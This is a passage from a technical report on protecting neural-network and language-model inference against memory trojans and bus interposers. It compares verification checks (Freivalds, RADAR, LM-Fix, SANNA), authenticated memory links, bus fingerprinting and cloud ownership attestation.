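Stefanov and colleagues propose adding memory checks to ORAM by storing in each bucket a hash of its contents and of the hashes in the two buckets below it. The chip reads a whole path anyway, so it can check the hashes along it and detect both altered and outdated data. Protection against replay does not require ORAM. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues leave addresses visible but encrypt the authentication tags on the bus with a counter that changes at every transfer. They report performance within 1 per cent of encryption alone when the memory uses AES-XTS.

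If the processor can detect altered and outdated data, a trojan on the bus can only watch the traffic or stop the machine. Hiding the access pattern then protects what the addresses would reveal, such as a secret architecture or the words of a prompt. Even with ORAM, anyone who counts the memory requests can estimate the length of a language model's answer, because the model reads through its weights for every token it generates.

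Hiding the access pattern also makes crashing the machine less useful to an attacker. A trojan that recognises words by their addresses could crash a server whenever a prompt mentioned a particular company, and the crashes would look ordinary. With the addresses hidden, the trojan could still crash the server, but it couldn't target prompts containing particular words.

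## Can the enclave check the computation instead of the memory?

An enclave can check a large matrix product much faster than it can compute one, but it still has to protect some memory. If a trojan has altered the weights, a correct computation with those weights can pass the check. If the trojan replaces the current input with an old one, the computation passes every arithmetic check because the network processes the old input correctly.

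### Freivalds' check

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), an enclave hands this work to a fast, untrusted graphics processor and then checks the results. The enclave does the rest itself, which for the image classifier VGG16 is about 1.5 per cent of the computation.

The check is an algorithm that Freivalds published in 1977. To test whether C = AB, the enclave draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the graphics processor returns 51 in place of 50. If each entry of r is 0 or 1, there are four possible vectors:

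| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short argument that the check misses an error at most half the time. If C has a wrong entry in column j and every entry of r except the j-th is fixed, the two sides can agree in that row for at most one value of the j-th entry. If that value is chosen at random from 0 and 1, the chance of a miss is at most 1/2. With a set S of possible values, it is at most 1/|S|, and k independent repetitions reduce the bound to 1/|S|ᵏ.

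Tramèr and Boneh draw random numbers from about a million values and check each layer twice, so an incorrect layer result passes about once in a trillion attempts. For a network with 50 layers, they put the chance that the enclave accepts an incorrect result below 1 in 22 billion.

Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. On client SGX, Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many pictures per second as the enclave could alone, or 4 to 11 times as many when it also hid the pictures from the graphics processor.

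### Wrong weights on both sides

Now suppose a trojan changes the 4 in A to 9 before either processor reads it. The graphics processor correctly multiplies the altered matrix and returns the rows (19, 22) and (78, 90). With r = (1, 1), the enclave gets (41, 168) on both sides, and the sides would match for any other r too. Lee and colleagues point out in their review that a user can trust a prediction only if both the input and the model's parameters are authentic.

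The random vector r also needs protection. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns proofs of language-model inference, notes that the error bound applies only to a wrong product fixed independently of r. An attacker who knows that r will be (1, 1) can add 5 to one entry of C and subtract 5 from its neighbour, and the sum will still match. An interposer may not need to know r. If the enclave stores r in memory it has already cleared and the interposer drops the write, the enclave reads back zeros. Both sides of the comparison are then zero, so any answer passes.

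*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a design for cryptographic computation with untrusted graphics processors, avoids these problems by fixing the order of its steps. The protected verifier ties A and B to authenticated records and freezes its copy of C before drawing the secret vector r, then uses only that copy. For an enclave facing a memory trojan, r and the result of the comparison would have to stay on the chip, and A, B and C would each have to stay there or carry a tag that detects old data.

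Tramèr and Boneh assume that the enclave is secure. That assumption was reasonable for their test machine, because client SGX detected altered and outdated memory. The same software would lose that protection on scalable SGX.

### Preparing the check in advance

Slalom has a faster version that also helps against altered weights. A network's weights W don't change while it is in use, so the enclave can calculate Wr once and keep the result. When the graphics processor later returns y as the product of an input x and the weights, the enclave checks whether y · r equals x · (Wr). The enclave no longer reads W, so if a trojan alters the weights after Wr has been calculated, the two values will differ. For VGG16, this version cut the data the enclave needed from 550 MB to 36 MB.

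Preparing Wr in advance helps language models even more. *Maverick* (2026) points out that the ordinary check takes as much work as repeating the product when a matrix multiplies a single vector, as happens when a model generates text for one user. With Wr prepared, a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs needs 16,384 multiplications for the check, compared with 67 million for the product.

The stored values also take up little space. A hypothetical model with 80 layers, each with seven matrices of 8,192 inputs, would need about 18 MB for one set of prepared products. That could fit in a server's cache, but software can't normally guarantee that data stay there, so the enclave would still need tags and version numbers for them. It would also have to replace r from time to time, because the chance of missing a wrong result grows with each use. After a million uses, the bound on that chance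 for one layer rises from one in a trillion to one in a million.

The attention step is harder to check because it multiplies by the key-value cache, which changes with every token, and because computers round the fractions it uses. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) replaces the exact check with one that uses normally distributed random numbers and accepts small differences. A garbled sixteen-bit value would usually cause an error larger than any sensible tolerance, but a small, deliberate change might not.

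Overhead also depends on the size of the matrices. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured a simple version with ten repetitions on three kinds of chip. This version added 200 to 2,900 per cent to the time for small matrices, and 3 to 12 per cent for matrices with at least 16,384 rows. Handling the ten random vectors together as one matrix reduces the overhead.

### Checksums over the weights

A checksum tests the weights directly. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and stores two bits of the sum on the chip. A secret key determines which weights have their signs reversed before they are added. The chip recomputes the two bits whenever it fetches weights, and if they differ from the stored ones, it sets the whole group to zero.

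On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips chosen to do the most damage. The ten flips cut accuracy from 70 to 0.2 per cent, and zeroing the affected groups restored it to between 61 and 66 per cent, depending on the group size. (The abstract gives the figure as above 69 per cent, but no result in the paper's table is that high.) In simulation, the check added 1.8 per cent to the running time for ResNet-18 and 5.3 per cent for the smaller ResNet-20.

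Two bits per group should work well against garbled blocks. RADAR builds each group from weights that lie far apart, so the 16 weights in a garbled block would normally belong to 16 different groups. A random new value changes a group's two bits about half the time, so all 16 groups would miss the garbling about once in 65,000 attempts. An attacker who can choose exact values has a better chance of avoiding detection, because small changes often leave the two bits unchanged. At the same group size, a model with 70 billion weights would need 34 MB of reference bits, compared with 5.6 KB for ResNet-18.

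*SANAI* avoids this storage by hiding error-correcting bits in the least significant bits of the weights. In tests with language models of up to 13 billion parameters, it could also repair damage. One attack flipped 160 bits and lowered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a knowledge test from 70 to 37 per cent, and SANAI restored it to 70. But this version normally covers at most 48 per cent of a model, and it assumes that errors don't reach the layers where it hides the correcting bits, which a trojan on the bus could also garble.

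Protecting only part of a model is risky in general. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots. When the defender protected the output layer, the attacker still broke the model with three bit flips elsewhere.

SANAI's separate hardware checker covers all the weights but only raises an alarm. It reads 16 eight-bit weights at a time, the size of one AES block, and tests them against 14 hidden bits. If these groups line up with the AES blocks, a garbled block would pass about once in 16,000 attempts. The checker adds 0.41 per cent to the area of a small accelerator and doesn't delay it.

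In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) check a language model for changed bits by feeding it a fixed test input after each answer and comparing the numbers in its last layer with stored ones. They flipped 500,000 single bits in each of ten models. With a test input of 200 tokens, the check detected 91 to 99.8 per cent of the flips and added 1 to 7.7 per cent to the running time. The flips it missed were mostly in the least significant bits and hardly affected the model. The check also detected every attack they tried that flipped 5 to 25 chosen bits.

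This method can only detect damage that is still there when the test runs. Flips caused by Rowhammer usually persist, but a trojan on the bus can alter data during a user's request and behave normally afterwards. Under AES-XTS, the trojan might also identify the test by its repeated ciphertext.

The key-value cache needs its own checksums. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, hashed the cache entries that several users share and checked the hash before each reuse. This detected all 120 injected flips, with no measurable slowdown when serving one request at a time. The check would still miss a flip that occurs after it but before the graphics processor reads the entry. Quality filters would rarely help, because flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions almost always left the text coherent, though often altered.

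### Running the network twice

Repeating a computation catches faults that happen only once, but not altered weights that both runs read from the same memory. Even if the alteration garbles the weights, the two runs will agree, because AES-XTS decrypts the same altered ciphertext to the same wrong values each time.

A second device with its own memory is more useful. *SANNA*, by Poptani, Mittal and colleagues, combines a fast, untrusted processor with slower, trusted ones. The fast processor computes a layer, and a trusted one repeats the computation while another trusted processor starts on the next layer with the unconfirmed result. If the two results for a layer differ, the system discards everything that followed and continues with the trusted result.

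On six image classifiers, this was on average 4 to 6 per cent slower than the untrusted processor alone, depending on the number of trusted processors. The worst case, with eight trusted processors, was 81 per cent slower. Without the untrusted processor's help, the average slowdown was 44 to 81 per cent, and in the worst case the network took 9.7 times as long. Poptani and colleagues report no detection rate. An exact comparison should catch any difference between the two results, but one master processor supplies the input to both sides, so if its memory returns an old picture, both sides will compute the same wrong answer.

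In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues run every operation twice while training language models, and report an overhead of 3 to 14 per cent. They keep it low by using idle time and by reusing calculations that training already repeats. The overhead would probably be higher for a model answering users, which doesn't repeat its calculations in this way. Requiring the two results to match exactly can also cause false alarms. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that a graphics processor may produce slightly different numbers when it repeats a calculation, even without a fault.

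### Limiting the range of values

Range limits reduce the damage without detecting its cause. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) record the largest values that a network's layers produce on training data, and later reduce anything larger to that limit. In one test, a fault changed a car's steering angle from 157 to −46 degrees, and the limits brought it back to 157.

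The share of injected faults that led to a wrong answer fell from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent across their image classifiers, with an average overhead of 0.53 per cent. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *FT2* that this method works less well for language models. Their version sets its limits from the first token of each answer and applies them to the rest. It prevented 93 per cent of wrong answers in seven models and added 3.4 per cent to the running time.

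Both teams assume that the memory is protected and that a single fault occurs during the computation. A garbled weight is present from the start and affects every token, so in FT2 it could inflate the first token's values and make the limits too wide. Limits from clean data would stop a garbled sixteen-bit weight from overwhelming the whole model, but the values computed from it might stay stuck at the limit. Attacker-chosen weights and replayed inputs usually produce ordinary values, which the limits don't change.

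*ReaLM* (2025), which adds arithmetic checksums to language models, also assumes that the chip fetches correct data from memory. Such methods are suited to faults inside the processor and offer little evidence about a trojan outside it.

### What each check catches

The table assumes that the attacker can't alter the check's own secrets and reference values.

| Check | Chosen weights | Garbled weights | Old input | Old feature map |
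|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds, reading the weights again | Missed | Missed if both sides read the same values | Missed | Missed |
| Freivalds, prepared in advance | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| RADAR | Often caught | Almost always caught | Missed | Missed |
| LM-Fix | Caught if present during the test | Caught if present during the test | Missed | Missed |
| Second run from the same memory | Missed | Missed if the damage repeats | Missed if replayed both times | Missed if replayed both times |
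| SANNA | Caught if only one device is affected | Caught if only one device is affected | Missed if it comes from the master | Caught if only one device is affected |
| Range limits | Missed | Less harmful | Missed | Missed |

### Tying the answer to the request

To detect old inputs, the hospital could send a fresh random value with every scan and accept only an answer that contains it. This check can fail if the enclave only copies the value into the answer, because the value might stay in the processor's cache while an interposer drops the writes that contain patient B's scan. The hospital would then receive patient B's random value with patient A's score. An ordinary encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because it checks the scan on arrival, before the enclave writes it to memory.

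The check has to cover the bytes that the network uses. The hospital could compute a MAC over the scan and the random value together. The enclave would recompute the MAC from the same copy of the scan that it feeds into the first layer, and release the answer only if the two MACs match. If it read the scan from memory once for the check and again for the network, the interposer could return different data each time. If the interposer replayed patient A's scan, random value and MAC together, the MACs would match, but the answer would contain patient A's random value, so the hospital would reject it.

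This requires a secret key that only the hospital and the enclave know. They would normally agree on the key after attestation, so an attacker who can forge attestation, as in TEE.fail, could obtain it and attach the right value to any answer.

Users of a language model could try a simpler check by asking it to repeat a random code word, which a reply to an old prompt wouldn't contain. But an interposer could let through the line of memory that holds the code word and drop the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens fills about 63 lines at four bytes per token, and the code word may occupy only one of them.

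Neither method protects what happens after the input. The interposer could let patient B's scan through, then return patient A's feature map to the second layer, or patient A's score just before the enclave signs the answer. To prevent this, the enclave could check its memory in software. It would hash each feature map when writing it, keep the hash on the chip, then hash the map again when reading it back and compare the two. In the example network from the start of the report, that means hashing about 6.4 MB twice per picture, which would take roughly 6 milliseconds at an assumed 2 GB per second.

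## Can the trojan or interposer itself be found or kept out?

Someone who opens the server can find an interposer, and a processor could detect one by its electrical effect on the memory bus. A trojan inside a purchased chip is much harder to find, because ordinary tests don't trigger it and the buyer has no clean copy to compare it with. A remote customer can't check for either, and has to rely on the machine's owner and the makers of its chips.

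### Testing a chip before use

Functional testing feeds inputs to a chip and compares its outputs with the expected ones. It works well for manufacturing faults, which usually affect many inputs, but it is unlikely to trigger a trojan in a memory controller that waits for one particular 64-bit value. A tester that tried a billion random values per second would need about 585 years on average to hit that value, and a factory can spend only seconds or minutes on each chip.

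*Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) lists equivalence checking and side-channel analysis as two other countermeasures against hardware trojans. Equivalence checking proves mathematically that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically for every input. A chip company can use it to compare its source code with the list of gates it sends to the factory, which would expose a trojan added in between. But if the supplier of the memory controller put the trojan in the source code, both descriptions contain it and the circuit passes the check.

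Side-channel analysis compares a chip's power consumption or timing with that of a chip known to be clean. Hu and colleagues estimate that the zeroing trojan Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2019 would take up only 0.09 per cent of the memory controller. The trojan that Das and colleagues put in an AES circuit raised the circuit's power consumption by 0.07 per cent. Normal manufacturing differences between two clean chips are typically larger than that. When the trojan comes with the purchased design, every chip contains it, so there is no clean chip to compare against.

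Warnecke, Speith and colleagues point out in *Evil from Within* that formal verification doesn't help if the malicious supplier carries it out. They think the buyer's only option is to reverse-engineer the circuit and look for malicious functions. Lee and colleagues note that people have recovered entire chip designs by removing a chip's layers and photographing them. But this destroys the chip, so it gives only indirect evidence about the chips that go into servers. Somebody also still has to work out what every part of the circuit does.

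Scanning the neural network can't reveal such a trojan, because the trojan doesn't alter the stored model. Warnecke and colleagues put one in a commercial Xilinx accelerator, where it replaces 30 of a traffic-sign classifier's weights as they stream into the chip. The classifier then identifies a stop sign bearing a trigger pattern as a right-of-way sign, although the weights in memory still match their cryptographic hash. The trojan makes the accelerator's circuit 0.24 per cent larger and no slower.

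### What formal verification has caught

Formal verification can find a trojan without triggering it, if the buyer has the source code and knows which behaviour to rule out. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues tested this on a small circuit that recognises handwritten digits using two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They added five trojans, all triggered by a particular sequence of inputs followed by a waiting period.

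| Payload | Accuracy once triggered |
|---|---:|
| None | 99.64% |
| Replaces one pixel path into the convolution | 96.96% |
| Replaces half the pixel paths | 45.42% |
| Replaces all the pixel paths | 11.4% |
| Replaces the weights | 6.32% |
| Leaks the weights through the output | 99.64% |

Seven days of simulation with randomly chosen pictures never set off the trigger. The researchers then used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a circuit can reach. They used it to check whether data could enter the convolution without coming from the on-chip memory, and whether weights could leave the circuit without passing through the convolution. It found all five trojans, in 0.3 seconds on average. A rare trigger doesn't hide a trojan from this check, because the model checker can find a forbidden path without a simulation that sets off the trigger.

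The result is good, but the case was easy because Chen, Huang and colleagues wrote both the trojans and the rules that expose them, and their network is tiny. The 2019 zeroing payload might satisfy both path rules, since it only blanks data on a legitimate path. A buyer of a memory controller would want a stronger rule, such as one requiring every value the processor writes to reach the bus unchanged. Proving this for a real controller, which reorders and delays requests, would be much harder. A proof about the source code also doesn't cover anything the factory adds later.

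### The electrical fingerprint of a wire

A processor could also watch for changes to the bus while the machine is running. The wires on a circuit board have small irregularities in shape and material, and each one reflects a little of the signal back to the sender. Time-domain reflectometry measures these echoes. Echoes from further along the wire arrive later, and because the irregularities differ between wires, each wire has its own pattern of echoes. Attaching a probe or a board changes the pattern.

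*A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base* (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, 2020) describes a design with a small reflectometer in the memory controller and another in the memory module. Each records the echoes of the bus's clock signal when the manufacturer or user sets up the machine, then keeps comparing new measurements with that recording. If the measurements stop matching the recording, the processor stops using the memory and the module refuses access.

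The echoes can be weaker than the electrical noise, so measuring them would normally require bulky equipment. The circuit instead compares the echo with a reference voltage many times and counts how often the echo is higher. The proportion of times it is higher indicates its voltage, with half meaning that it equals the reference. The circuit can locate a change to within about a millimetre by shifting the moment of measurement in steps of 11 picoseconds.

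The prototype monitored single wires, 25 centimetres long, at 156 MHz, far below the speed of server memory. It detected a different chip of the same model swapped in at the far end, a wire soldered to the line, and a magnetic probe held near the line without touching it. The soldered wire left a permanent change, even after it was removed. In a test with six wires, the circuit mistook one for another in less than 0.06 per cent of cases at room temperature, 0.14 per cent when the temperature varied between 23 and 75 degrees, and up to 0.27 per cent under vibration.

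These rates are too high for a server that acts on every measurement. A check takes up to 50 microseconds, so the circuit could make 20,000 checks a second, and at a rate of 0.06 per cent it would raise about 12 false alarms a second. Combining many measurements should help with random noise, but less with a lasting change such as a rise in temperature. Xu, Mauldin and colleagues expect that monitoring several wires would reduce the errors sharply, but they didn't test this. Monitoring more wires would also help because a probe on a single data wire might leave the clock signal's echoes unchanged.

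*Runtime Detection of Probing/Tampering on Interconnecting Buses* (2021) proposes detecting probes and interposers with a simpler measurement. Anything attached to the wire changes the electrical load on the transmitter, which slightly shifts the timing of the outgoing signal. A small digital circuit beside the transmitter tracks that shift.

Either method can only detect a change from an earlier state. If an interposer or a trojan in the memory chip is already present when the machine takes its first fingerprint, the fingerprint will include it. A trojan in the memory controller doesn't alter the bus, and might be able to interfere with the reflectometer next to it.

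### Memory links that detect missing writes

With an authenticated link, the processor can detect tampering without looking for the device responsible. In SecDDR, the design by Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues, the processor and the memory module each count transfers and use the count to encrypt the authentication tags on the bus. Suppose both counts are at 40 when the processor writes patient B's score. If an interposer drops the write, the processor moves on to 41 but the module stays at 40. At the next read, the module encrypts the tag with one count and the processor decrypts it with another, so that tag and all later ones come out wrong.

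An attacker could try to keep the counts matched by turning the write into a read. SecDDR prevents this by using odd numbers for writes and even numbers for reads. The attacker could also send the write to a different address, leaving the old score in place. To detect this, the processor adds an encrypted checksum of the data and the address, which the module verifies before storing anything. These measures would stop DDRop's dropped writes.

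They wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which only reads repeated ciphertext from the bus. SecDDR can also use counter mode, which hides the repeats, but this reduces its speed advantage. In simulations of a four-core processor, SecDDR with AES-XTS was 18.8 per cent faster than an integrity tree with counter mode, but only 9.6 per cent faster when both used counter mode. About half of the larger gain therefore comes from weaker encryption.

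SecDDR needs new memory modules. The manufacturer puts the counter, a key and a certificate in the chip that stores the error-correcting code, and the processor checks the certificate when the machine starts. The other chips on the module can be malicious, because their data must match the tag. The error-correction chip has to be trustworthy, although a trojan there could replay old data only in combination with another trojan, such as one in the module's shared command chip that withholds writes from the data chips.

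The CXL standard for expansion links has an optional protection called Integrity and Data Encryption. It encrypts and authenticates the traffic between the processor and the device, so an interposer on the link can't read, change or replay it. But the protection ends at the device's controller, so a malicious device can still drop writes or create aliases after receiving the requests correctly.

| Defence | Controller, before memory encryption | Controller, after memory encryption | Memory bus | Memory device |
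|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fingerprint | No | No | Devices added after the first recording | Only a later replacement |
| SecDDR | No | Tampering, if the trojan comes after the tag's encryption | Tampering, but not reading | Trojans in the data chips |
| CXL link encryption | No | Only if the trojan comes after the link's encryption | Reading and tampering | No |

### Is memory inside the package safe?

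Some threat models for graphics processors trust memory in the processor's package because it has no exposed bus. That is reasonable if the attacker is a technician with an interposer. But high-bandwidth memory normally comes from specialised memory companies, so trusting it means trusting another company's design and factory.

This trust can make an attack easier. If the designers decide that memory in the package needs no encryption, a trojan in one of the memory dies (the individual pieces of silicon) can read plaintext. It could look for a trigger in the pictures or change chosen weights, at least in the data stored on its die.

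Williams, Nabeel and colleagues examine a wider version of the problem in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026). Processor makers increasingly assemble a package from several small chips, called chiplets. One company now designs nearly all the chiplets in a product and another manufactures them, but Williams and colleagues expect future packages to combine chiplets from many suppliers, some of them untrustworthy.

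In such a package, a trojan can attack memory that its own chiplet isn't allowed to use. Chiplets exchange messages to keep their cached copies of data consistent. The trojan watches these messages for a target address and requests exclusive ownership of the data there, which makes the other chiplets discard their copies. It then intercepts the confirmations and writes a false value to main memory. Every message follows the rules, so nothing looks wrong. Encryption at the memory controller wouldn't help if the controller encrypted the false value like any ordinary write.

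The proposed defence is built into the silicon base that connects the chiplets. The industry also calls this base an interposer, but it is unrelated to the boards that attackers use. A trusted factory could make the base with older, cheaper technology and include circuits that check each request against a list of permitted addresses. On a simulated 64-core processor, the checks on cache messages slowed programs running on a single core by about 4 per cent on average. Williams and colleagues are mostly reviewing their own earlier designs.

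Permission checks don't detect a memory chiplet that accepts a legitimate request and returns the wrong data. Williams and colleagues suggest storing error-correcting codes or checksums in a separate, trusted memory chiplet. This should expose most replays, because old data would rarely match the current checksum. They call these protections cryptographic, but ordinary checksums use no secret key, so a malicious memory chiplet could calculate a change that leaves the checksum the same. A MAC would prevent this. Their review also excludes vertically stacked chips, so it doesn't cover trojans that attack from one layer of a stack to the next.

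### Guarding the machine

The simplest defence against an interposer is to keep attackers away from the server. A data centre can lock its racks, record who opens them and inspect the memory sockets after maintenance. Inspection should reveal an interposer on a separate board, but not a trojan inside a chip or an interposer built into an ordinary-looking module. A manufacturer can also seal the whole computer in a case with sensors, as IBM did with its 4765 security coprocessor, but Xu, Mauldin and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive.

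A remote customer cannot see any of these precautions. An attestation report identifies the code and the processor, but not the building the machine is in. Flashbots, a company that develops software for blockchain trading, calls it "surprisingly hard" to be sure which provider hosts a machine. Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) defines its format. Intel has also released the first version of a tool that extracts the machines' identities, as Benny_Intel announced in *Platform Ownership Endorsements* on the company's forum.

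*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes how a customer can check that a server is in a provider's inventory. When the provider installs a server, the server generates an identity number, and the provider signs a statement that this number is in its inventory. Every attestation report from the server contains the same number. A hospital that wants to send scans to that provider compares the number in the report with the signed statement, and rejects reports from machines that the provider hasn't endorsed.

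This would block the easiest use of TEE.fail, in which someone extracts the key from a machine at home and poses as a cloud server. It wouldn't help if an insider extracted the key from an endorsed machine, because the forged reports would contain an endorsed number. The endorsement also doesn't cover the graphics processor, so by itself it wouldn't prevent an attacker from borrowing an Nvidia attestation from another computer.

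The endorsement also records ownership at only one moment. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could carry an endorsed server out of the building, and the server would keep producing acceptable reports until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

They also helped design an alternative, described in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). It links the virtual machine's attestation to the server's Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that the provider vouches for. The customer sends a fresh challenge to both the virtual machine and the chip and times their replies, since a long detour through another machine would delay them. On servers that a customer rents whole, the design also checks the hypervisor, which Intel's endorsement doesn't cover. The design is harder to install as a result, and it still relies on the provider to guard the hardware.

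| What the customer wants to know | Evidence the customer can check | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine processor is running the right code | Attestation report | That nobody has extracted the signing key |
| The server belongs to a known provider | Endorsement or linked security chip | The provider's records |
| The server is still in the data centre | Reply times, as a rough indication | The provider's inventory and guards |
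| Nobody has fitted an interposer | None | Access controls and inspections |
| The chips contain no trojan | None | The chip makers and their suppliers |

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach see two directions for the chips themselves. One is for a single company to control the manufacture, installation and operation of the servers, as Apple does for its own cloud AI service. This leaves fewer companies to trust but gives outsiders no independent way to verify the hardware. The other is hardware that outsiders can verify, with keys that come from each chip's physical irregularities instead of from the manufacturer, which they treat as an open research problem.
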